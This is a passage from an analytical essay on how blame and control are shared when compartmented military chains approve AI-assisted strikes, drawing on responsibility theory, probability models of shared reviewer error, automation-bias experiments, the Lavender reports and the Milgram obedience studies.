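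Suppose a reviewer believes that 2% of listings are wrong and that each of three other reviewers independently misses 1 wrong listing in 10. The reviewer has no special reason to doubt this building and approves it. That approval contributes to a wrongful strike only if the listing is wrong and all the others miss the mistake:

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00002

The reviewer should therefore expect the approval to be decisive for a wrongful strike in 2 cases per 100,000. If this is one of those cases, the reviewer's causal responsibility is still 1, but the degree of blame is only 0.00002. A reviewer working alone with the same beliefs would have a degree of blame of 0.02, a thousand times higher, for approving the same building on the same evidence. The low figure depends on the reviewers missing mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they all read the same record.

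If the four reviewers share these beliefs, their degrees of blame add up to 8 in 100,000, while the people in the building suffer the full harm. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses a similar kind of gap, in which some individuals are responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the damage. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is one possible case.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate blame under uncertainty with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. When they all shoot, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have zero, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The blanks reduce each marksman's blame without making the prisoner any safer. Compartments can reduce the blame of officers in a chain in the same way, even if nobody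 set them up for that purpose.

Ignorance of a danger does not always excuse someone from blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero when judged by what they believed. But if medical publications document the danger well, a court may judge the doctor by what they should have believed, and the degree of blame is then high.

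The same change of standard can greatly increase the reviewer's figure. Suppose the command had circulated an audit that found that 10% of records this old were wrong and that reviewers missed nine errors in ten. A reviewer who had read it would calculate 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 7 in 100, which is more than 3,000 times the original figure. A reviewer who ignored the audit would deserve to be judged by the higher figure. If the command had instead restricted the audit to a compartment, it would be much harder to say that the reviewer should have known.

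These figures do not measure guilt, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally. On their definitions, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but that does not settle whether he acted wrongly. The two measures do show that a person can cause an outcome they could not have expected. Secrecy affects only what the person could have expected.

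### Whether a procedure can guarantee that someone is responsible

An armed force might try to design a procedure that never produces a responsibility gap. Braham and van Hees proved that, for decisions with at least three possible outcomes, any such procedure must have a dictator or allow fragmentation. A dictator here is someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever everybody else does. Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

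Fragmentation is familiar from complicated strikes. The analyst may be responsible for the false entry, the weapons specialist for the size of the bomb, and the commander for attacking at midday, when the building was full. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to gaps and think it is often harmless because it reflects people's different roles. But it lets those who want to escape blame argue endlessly about whose feature mattered most. The theorem shows that under every procedure of this kind, some combination of choices leads to a gap or to fragmentation, but it does not show how often this happens.

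Naumov and Tao studied simpler decisions, in which the only outcomes are yes and no and everyone knows what the others have already done. They count a person as responsible if, at some point, that person could have prevented the outcome regardless of what anyone else did. They proved that such a procedure is free of responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, at some moment one person could settle the matter either way. The equivalence does not hold once a third option such as "maybe" is available.

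Their example of a procedure with gaps in responsibility is the launch of an American Minuteman II nuclear missile. The President must authorise it, and then two officers, whose keys are 12 feet apart, must turn them at the same time. If the missile is launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. But none of them could have guaranteed a launch, since either officer might have refused and the President could not turn the keys. So if the country is under nuclear attack and the order to retaliate is not carried out, nobody is responsible for the failure.

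This depends partly on how responsibility is defined. Most people would say that an officer who refuses to turn a key is responsible for stopping the launch. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, that officer's degree of responsibility is 1, the maximum, if the other officer was turning the second key.

An approval chain for ordinary strikes works like the missile procedure. If every reviewer can refuse, all of them are responsible for a strike that goes ahead, so there is no responsibility gap for the civilians it kills. A gap could arise when a strike does not happen, for example if a reviewer refuses to approve an attack on a rocket launcher and the launcher later kills people in a town. The theorem therefore does not prove that shared approval leaves nobody responsible for a wrongful strike.

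*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) addresses the complaint that too many people are responsible at once. It considers procedures in which people act in turn and know all the earlier moves. The paper proves that if such a procedure never makes two people responsible for the same outcome, it too must be an elected dictatorship, and if only two people take part, one of them must be a dictator from the start. In ten of the American colonies, one of the paper's examples, the assembly, the governor and the king could each block a bill, so all three shared responsibility for any bill that became law. Both theorems support concentrating the decision in one person, although having a single named authoriser has drawbacks of its own.

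When work is divided into compartments, we can no longer assume that everyone knows what has already happened. For such cases, Naumov and Tao hold someone responsible only if that person had a way to prevent the outcome and knew what that way was. In their example of drawing straws, Bob could have avoided the long straw by picking the other one, but he did not know which was which, so it would be unfair to blame him. The equivalence no longer holds under this definition, because although a procedure has no gaps if there is always a moment at which someone knows how to bring about either outcome, some procedures without such a person also have no gaps.

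In the running example, this stricter condition gives different results for preventing the strike and for preventing a wrong decision about the building. Everyone whose refusal would have stopped the strike could knowingly have prevented it, because they all knew how to refuse. But a commander who does not know what the building is would have to guess at the right decision, since refusing would also be a mistake if it really were a storehouse.

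If the commander can have the record checked, checking it before deciding is a reliable way to avoid a mistake, and a commander who does not do so is responsible for the mistake. If the only proof is in a programme that the commander has never heard of, neither the commander nor the other reviewers can use this method. Several people are then responsible for the strike, but there is a responsibility gap over the false belief that led to it.

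Braham and van Hees call a similar situation an epistemic void. Everyone involved has a justified but false belief, and so gives no weight to the possibility that turns out to be real. They once considered such cases too peculiar to worry about in committees, but later conceded that this reassurance is not very convincing elsewhere. Such cases could plausibly arise in a compartmented chain, but only if people give the possibility of error no weight at all. A reviewer who thinks that 2% of listings are wrong gives it some weight, and could have lowered the risk by refusing. On that reading, almost anyone who approves a strike is responsible for any mistake in it. The way to avoid this harsh conclusion is to argue that refusing was not a reasonable alternative. Whether it was reasonable is the hardest part of the question for a commander in wartime, but Braham and van Hees simplify their proof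 by treating all alternatives as reasonable.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

An organisation can nearly always punish somebody for an outcome, but that person may not be able to answer for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator with little control over a highly automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

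Her main case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as it should but jammed open and let cooling water escape. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

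Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", although its report also described systemic problems. Elish argues that others had shaped what the operators could know and do, though she does not deny that the operators made things worse. Designers had left vital information off the panels, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters and told workers to cut corners in testing the valves. The case shows how people can misplace blame after an accident, but a few famous disasters are not enough to establish how often this happens.

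In the running example, the target officer is in a similar position to the operators. The officer's name is on the folder, and the screen showed "storehouse". Compartments make the officer more likely to take the blame, because investigators without special access can find the folder but not the footage. According to Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), senior leaders benefit when they claim that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, because accountability is then diluted at the top and falls mostly on people at the bottom.

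The sceptic requires someone who can answer for the outcome. If that only means somebody will be punished, a chain of command can meet the requirement by scapegoating a junior officer, without increasing anyone's control. If it means someone can fairly be held responsible, it depends on what that person knew and could do, and adds little to the other requirements.

### What a commander should have known

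Military law has long had to deal with commanders who say that they did not know. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent, report and punish them. The US Army lawyer Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), proposes to define meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. In his view, commanders must be able to do three things with an autonomous weapon:

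- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces
- limit at least the time and area in which it operates
- investigate why it did something unexpected

Miller's list was meant for weapons that choose their own targets, but it can be adapted to targeting software. A commander would need to know how old the underlying records are and how often the software's detections are wrong. The commander would also need to limit when staff may rely on the detections, and be able to find out afterwards why a civilian building appeared as a storehouse.

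The duty to know is the most useful part of the doctrine here. According to Miller, commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates that they should have known were unreliable. In the version without compartments, this rebuts much of the sceptic's argument. A commander who knew the database was full of old entries, and approved a long list without asking about them, cannot use ignorance as a complete excuse.

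Because of the compartments, the footage was not reasonably available to this commander. But Miller stresses that the doctrine covers every level of command, including the senior civilians who lead the armed forces. The US Secretary of Defense can create special access programmes and also has authority over the commanders who approve strikes. Someone in that office could have ordered staff to compare the footage with the target list. The sceptic's claim that nobody meets the requirements is therefore stronger for the four reviewers than for the most senior leaders.

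The Secretary could reasonably be expected to know that secret programmes hold facts reviewers need, and to arrange a way to check, but not to know about one building among thousands. Filler argues for this kind of responsibility. He attributes accountability gaps to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to the technology, and compares commanders with a ship's captain. The navy can remove a captain over a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep, because she must build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision.

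As that comparison shows, whether it is fair to make someone answer for an organisation's failures depends on the penalty. A captain can fairly lose command for running a bad organisation, even if he could not have prevented the collision, but prison requires more personal fault. Making a minister answer for a badly designed chain also does not provide the control over individual attacks that Roff and Moyes wanted, because the minister controls each strike only indirectly.

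Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their forces, but an honest mistake about a building is not usually a war crime. If nobody in the chain committed a crime, the commander may not be liable under this doctrine, although the separate duty to take precautions still applies. Miller's definition also risks being circular. He derives command responsibility from a commander's broad control over operations, so command responsibility cannot by itself explain what that control consists of. That explanation has to come from his three practical requirements.

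### Control without a single controller

Many writers on military practice would reject the sceptic's earlier claim that human control needs one person who controls the outcome. Miller cites Merel Ekelhof, who argued in 2018 that abstract ideas about human supervision have little value if they ignore how armed forces operate. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of human judgements spread over the life of a system. Developers choose the training data and decide what the screen shows. Commanders decide where, when and against what kinds of target their forces may use the system. Operators guide it, watch it and can end an attack.

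On this view, operators may be tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with the machine, and in some ways have the least control of anyone involved. Limits that a commander sets beforehand may protect civilians better than an operator who has two seconds to press a stop button.

The objection to a single controller is sound. A surgeon and an anaesthetist control an operation together because they can talk, even though the surgeon does not know everything the anaesthetist knows and neither of them made the drugs. If the patient's heart falters, the anaesthetist tells the surgeon, who stops. No member of the team has to know everything, as long as what one of them notices can reach another who can act on it in time.

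As with the tracking condition, the running example can pass this test only without compartments. Without them, the reviewers had shared control, though they may have used it carelessly. With them, the reviewers and the people who filmed the civilians are like a surgeon and an anaesthetist in separate rooms, each unaware that the other is treating the same patient.

Just Security's article says that "No single actor bears all responsibility". This can be true when control is shared well, but also when everyone in the chain reasonably assumes that somebody else has checked. The article acknowledges the risk of assuming that control exists where it does not, and asks states to specify who exercises judgement, when and where. If the chain is compartmented, states would also have to specify how a warning gets from one compartment to another.

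The sceptic can accept this and make a narrower claim: people control a strike together only if the decisive facts can reach someone with the power to stop it. If secrecy rules keep those facts from everyone who has that power, the people in the chain do not control whether the strike hits the right building, either singly or as a group, even though several of them could have prevented it. The objection about shared control does not refute this narrower claim, but the claim no longer applies to every divided chain, or even to every chain with compartments. It would not apply to the running example if one officer had clearance for both the footage and the target list, and enough time to compare them.

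## Whether several approvals amount to a real check

Having several people check a strike adds protection only if they tend to miss different mistakes. If they do, the divided chain does not depend on any one person being right. A target officer, a lawyer, a commander and a launch crew each have a chance to notice a mistake about a building. Pharmacists and airline pilots check one another's work for the same reason.

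### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose that each of n reviewers misses a wrong listing with probability q. If the reviewers err independently, so that one person's miss makes another's no more likely, the chance that all of them miss it is:

qⁿ

If four reviewers each miss one wrong entry in ten, and their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss the same wrong entry is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If 20 entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong, an average of 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 wrong entries per list will get past all four. A force could then expect to strike one wrong target for every 500 such lists.

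Now suppose that a share β of each reviewer's misses is common to all of them. This is shared error: several reviewers miss a mistake together because they rely on the same source or tool. Engineers use a similar model for backup pumps that a single fault can disable at once. The chance that everyone misses a wrong listing is then about:

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that all the reviewers miss a mistake for the same reason, and the second is the chance that they all miss it for separate reasons. If half of the misses are shared (β = 0.5), the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.05⁴, which is small enough to ignore. About 1 of the 20 wrong entries then gets through, which is 500 times as many as before, although each reviewer is just as careful.

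These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real targeting staff. The table shows how many of the 20 wrong entries get through on average as the number of reviewers grows.

| Reviewers | No shared misses | 10% of misses shared | 50% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1.003 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 1.0001 |

When half the misses are shared, a second reviewer nearly halves the number of wrong strikes, but further reviewers prevent almost no more. However many reviewers there are, the chance of a miss cannot fall below βq, the chance of a shared miss.

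The value of β depends on the kind of mistake as well as on the staff. If somebody mistypes a coordinate, a planner who looks at a map may well catch it after others have missed it. But all four reviewers of the wrongly listed building rely on the same database record, so for that mistake β is close to 1 and four approvals protect little better than one. Compartments can also make q close to 1. If the only proof of the mistake is in footage that no reviewer can see, all four will almost certainly miss it, however independently they think.

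### What each reviewer expects of the others

The earlier calculation of a reviewer's degree of blame assumed that the other three reviewers erred independently. A reviewer who believes this would expect only 20 × 0.1³ = 0.02 wrong entries per list to escape the other three, and to catch nine-tenths of those. If half the misses are shared, about 1 wrong entry per list escapes the other three, 50 times as many. The reviewer will also catch only about 1 in 400 of these, because whatever misled the others nearly always misleads this reviewer too.

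The false belief can also make people less careful. Someone who thinks three colleagues will catch almost everything has little reason to spend an afternoon checking one old record. Suppose all four reviewers relax for this reason and each now misses three wrong entries in ten. If half the misses are shared, about 3 of the 20 wrong entries get through, compared with 2 for one careful reviewer working alone.

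The four people were meant to do different checks. The lawyer checks the law, the crew checks the weapon settings, and each may catch a kind of mistake that the others would not recognise. This is a good reason to have specialists, but it also means that fewer people check any particular fact than the number of signatures suggests. Suppose the target officer misses one wrong entry in ten, the commander misses half of those that remain, and the lawyer and crew cannot find any. The chance that all four miss a wrong entry is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.05, so one wrong entry in 20 again gets through, this time without any shared error.

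Extra reviewers will also sometimes stop strikes on genuine targets. If each of four independent reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct entries, only about 798 pass all four reviews. A commander could reasonably prefer one reviewer with different evidence to three more who read the same folder.

### How much time a decision gets

A reviewer's chance of missing a mistake also depends on how much time they have for each target. On the first day of the Iran war, there was a strike about every 86 seconds on average, but reviewers had more time than that per target if they started earlier and worked in parallel. For example, 20 teams working ten hours a day for five days before the war could have spent an hour on each of the 1,000 targets.

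Parallel work helps the authoriser much less. A commander who personally approves 1,000 targets in a three-hour briefing has 10.8 seconds for each, however long the staff took to prepare them. The commander can delegate some approvals or look only at the doubtful cases, but the second option works only if the staff recognise which cases are doubtful. When targets are prepared early, the evidence may also be out of date by the time of the strike.

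The pressure is greater for targets that staff find once fighting has begun. The essay in War on the Rocks argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while selecting targets at machine speed. It calls for allied governments to redesign oversight and agree now which judgements should remain human. The argument is persuasive for a target found ten minutes ago, but weaker for a list prepared over several weeks, because a force could use the hours its software saves to check the list. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

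### Experiments on automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question what they are shown. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, and psychologists have studied it since the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described people who used an automated aid as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. Later researchers distinguished errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

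David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the experiments in 2016 and reported that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore not solve the problem. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) described a similar pattern outside the laboratory, saying that people who supervise AI agents review the agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful.

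Better software may still be worth having. Suppose a new system cuts the wrong entries on a list from 20 to 5, but its good record leads each reviewer to miss three in ten of the wrong entries instead of one in ten. If half the misses are shared, about 0.75 wrong entries get through, down from 1 before. But if the system only cuts the wrong entries to 10, about 1.5 get through, which makes the list more dangerous than before.

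Few of these experiments tested soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took the test in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which two of the same researchers ran. The researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

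Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see every feature clearly. In the test rounds, they gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI system or a human analyst, described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

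The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When given AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of it in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers also estimated how often participants followed the AI when it was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI. The estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, and their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, do not overlap.

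This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but they cannot account for everything that changed between 2022 and 2025, including the spread of chatbots. The researchers think the three-year gap matters little, because identifying the aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. The cadets were also volunteers. Of those invited, 45% took part, and they received a small amount of course credit.

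The participants had an easier job than the reviewers of a target list. They gave an answer before they saw the advice, and in the easier rounds the picture was enough to show when the advice was wrong. A lawyer who opens the folder on the wrongly listed building sees the word "storehouse" first and has no picture of what happens inside. The experiment can therefore show whether people use evidence they have, but not how they would do without it.

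The cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey called the adviser extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it said the adviser was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right in this experiment, although it is usually sensible to trust a tested adviser more. If every reviewer in a chain sees the same reassuring label on the same entry, the label could lead them all to the same mistake and so raise β. The size of any such effect is unknown because the participants worked alone.

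### Rejecting good advice

The same experiment suggests that people also often make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. By the researchers' count, cadets did this in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, so the cadets were more resistant to bad advice but only about as willing as the public to accept good advice.

The figure probably overstates people's distrust of the AI. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they count 516 rounds, and only about 524 should have involved AI advice of any kind, since 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, and many of the apparent rejections may have come from people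 who already had the right answer and saw no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

Rejecting good advice can kill people. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A commander who responds to automation bias by telling staff to distrust the software may lead them to reject the only source that is right.

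Software can lower β in the formula if it draws on evidence that the human reviewers do not have, such as recent images of people entering a building, but not if it reads the same old record they do.

### The reports about Lavender

The best-known account of a review that took only seconds comes from the war in Gaza. On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers spoke to him. The Guardian's print report, carried on Magzter as *The Machine Did It Coldly*, quotes one who spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The officer said, "I had zero added-value as a human ..."

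Officers used the 20 seconds to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male, according to the passage of the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024). The investigation also reported that the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. Fuller quotations in Common Dreams indicate that officers checked more at first and later confirmed only that the target was a man.

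According to Ynetnews, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit examined a random sample of its results and concluded that it was right 90% of the time. If that rate had held for all 37,000 people the system reportedly identified, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. A check on whether the target is male cannot catch a man the system has wrongly marked as a fighter. For those mistakes q is 1, and spending 20 minutes on the same check instead of 20 seconds would not have helped.

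Lack of time may not fully explain a 20-second review either. Reviewing 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. An officer quoted in The Conversation said that people could not feasibly review every target, but that depends on how many people the army assigned. If a hundred analysts divided 37,000 people among themselves and spent 20 minutes on each, they would need about 12 ten-hour days. Twenty minutes might still be too little for a sound judgement, but it would let them look at some of the intelligence.

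This fits a distinction that Kahn and colleagues draw. They use "automation bias" only for a mistake by the person using the software, and treat orders to trust software more than it deserves as a failure by the organisation. In a footnote, they say early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted. The footnote and the officer's account are compatible, because someone can spend 20 seconds on a decision without being limited to 20 seconds.

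The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account as a whole. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and did not provide a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each identified target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for every target.

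The accounts may differ partly because the army described what its directives require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate on that point, but they cannot both be right about whether Lavender identified suspected fighters. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, asks whether there was any second stage of vetting. If other staff later compared each person with separate intelligence, the 20-second check would have been one weak step in a stronger process. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

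The 20-second figure has since appeared in many articles, but most of them rely on the same interviews, so it looks better supported than it is. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the unnamed sources' claims. The testimony is detailed and comes from people who said they had used the system, so it deserves to be taken seriously as an account of what some officers did, but it does not establish how the whole army reviewed its targets.

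### What an approval button shows

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has answered such concerns much as Admiral Cooper did. Lyngaas reports that Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

On 16 September, witnesses challenged this kind of answer before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that an approval button does not demonstrate human control. She drew attention to how much time and information the person pressing it has. Under the three tests, the button is evidence of authority, while her argument concerns capacity and knowledge.

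Her point is logically correct, but the hearing did not show how often American approvals are empty. The hearing also does not independently confirm +972's Lavender article, because the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's page for it, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists that article among the documents submitted for the record.

Figures on what reviewers reject, and why, would be better evidence than a record of approvals. If 20 entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong and the first reviewer catches nine in ten of them, that reviewer should reject about 18. A staff that has approved 1,000 targets in a row either started with an unusually accurate list or is missing mistakes, and the record of approvals would look the same in both cases.

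Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. This would help if that source's information had a different origin from the AI's, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent. If Maven proposed the wrongly listed building because the old database called it a storehouse, a commander could check the same database, find the analyst's entry and record the target as verified.

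## Refusing an order in a divided chain

The reviewers described so far were trying to carry out a lawful order properly, and their checks were meant to catch honest mistakes. But a commander may order a crime, and then the check is a subordinate who refuses. Refusal works if a subordinate who sees that an order is unlawful can stop the act by declining to do their part. The subordinate needs the knowledge, capacity and authority that the three tests require, and also the will to disobey.

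### The duty to disobey

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, but under international law they have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful ones, meaning orders whose illegality is obvious without legal advice. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, soldiers who commit war crimes on orders escape guilt only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its military courts apply a similar rule, under which obedience is no defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

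The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from an Israeli court, which wrote after a massacre at the village of Kafr Qasim that such an order has a black flag flying above it. In October 1956 the border police brought forward a curfew on Arab villages, with orders to shoot anyone found outdoors. Labourers who had not heard about the change were still coming home from work, and police killed nearly 50 people. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same instructions but held their fire.

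The officers who held their fire could see whom they would be shooting. In a variant of the running example, the commander knows that civilians use the building and wants it destroyed anyway. The commander asks the target officer for a folder on a storehouse, asks the lawyer whether the force may attack a storehouse, and sends the crew a set of coordinates. Each task looks ordinary and lawful. If the only evidence of the crime is in a special access programme that only the commander can see, nobody else has a reason to refuse. The commander exploits their ignorance, and the law will probably excuse them all because of it.

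The law also favours obedience when a subordinate is unsure. The US Manual for Courts-Martial allows courts to infer that a military order is lawful, and warns that subordinates disobey at their own peril. An officer who refuses a doubtful order has committed an offence if it turns out to be lawful, while one who obeys an unlawful order can often plead that the illegality was not obvious. Armies have a good reason for this rule, since they could not fight if every soldier waited for proof that an order was lawful. But it means that subordinates who are allowed to see less of an operation can safely refuse fewer orders.

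In the original version of the example, everyone believes the record, so no one has knowingly ordered anything unlawful and the duty never applies.

### Experiments on passing an order along

Even people who can see the harm may go along with it, and dividing the task seems to make this more likely. The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes how volunteers were told to punish a man's mistakes in a memory test with increasingly strong electric shocks. The machine had 30 switches, labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the last switch and 14 stopped earlier.

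Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) analysed 21 of them together. In one version, the volunteer only read out the test words while an actor posing as another volunteer pressed the switches. The table compares this version with four others.

| Version | Continued to the last switch |
|---|---|
| Volunteer gives the shocks and hears the victim cry out from another room | 25 of 40 |
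| Another person gives the shocks while the volunteer reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the victim's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the volunteer to carry on | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |

Nearly all the volunteers continued when somebody else gave the shocks, although the test still needed them to read the words. Why they continued is uncertain, because only one version of the test separated volunteers from the switches in this way, and those volunteers also watched a peer obey, which may have made obeying seem normal.

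Other versions of Milgram's experiment are also relevant to divided chains. A launch crew far from its target is far from its victims, which should make obedience more likely. The crew may also be far from its commander. Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when the experimenter had left, but military discipline holds at a distance much better than a psychologist's authority. Obedience fell most when volunteers saw two peers refuse. Compartments can remove this influence, because an officer who withdraws from a secret operation may not be free to tell colleagues.

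In Australia, Kilham and Mann (1974) compared "transmitters", who passed on the order to give a shock, with "executants", who carried it out. Transmitters were more likely to obey to the end. Blass (1999), who reviewed later versions of Milgram's work, reports that 28% of the executants obeyed fully (40% of the 25 men and 16% of the 25 women). He found no lower rate for any standard version of the experiment. The rate may have been low because the executants took their orders from someone they thought was a fellow volunteer, rather than from a scientist.

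Knowing about these results may not help much. In an unpublished 1982 study that Blass describes, Shelton had 24 people read a detailed summary of Milgram's experiment and then put them in charge of a similar one. They knew that the person receiving the shocks was acting, but not that the person giving them was acting too. This second actor cursed, complained of stomach pains and pleaded to stop, but 22 of the 24 participants ordered the actor to continue to 450 volts. This result gives armies reason to doubt that they can rely on classroom lessons about unlawful orders.

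More recent experiments have used real shocks. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies, with 40 and 48 people. Participants sent orders to a human or a robot, which then gave another participant a mildly painful shock or held back. Each shock earned the sender five euro cents. As commanders, participants freely chose whether to order a shock in each of 60 rounds. As intermediaries, they had to pass on the experimenter's orders, which called for a shock in 30 of the 60 rounds.

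Intermediaries in the first study relayed an average of 24.6 of the 30 ordered shocks. In both studies, they rated their responsibility for the outcome at about 56 on a scale of 0 to 100, while commanders gave ratings between 76 and 86. The lower rating is reasonable, since someone else gave the order. But responsibility does not seem to simply pass to the person who gave it. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) used people's judgements of time as an indirect measure of their sense of having caused an outcome. This sense fell both in people who acted under orders and in those who gave them.

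In each of Caspar and Ioumpa's studies, ten participants, about a quarter of the first group and a fifth of the second, refused to give shocks that the experimenter had ordered. They risked only a few cents and the experimenter's disapproval.

### Delegating to software

Orders now also go to machines, and Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what people ask of them and what the machines do. In the first of 13 experiments, participants saw die rolls on a screen and earned more money the higher the number they reported. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a simple program do the reporting, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

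- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number.
- About 50% were honest when they picked examples for the program to learn from.
- About 15% were honest when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

People cheated most when they could ask for a result without saying how to get it. A political leader who demands more targets per day from a software system gives a similar instruction, and nobody has to write down that the system should accept weaker evidence.

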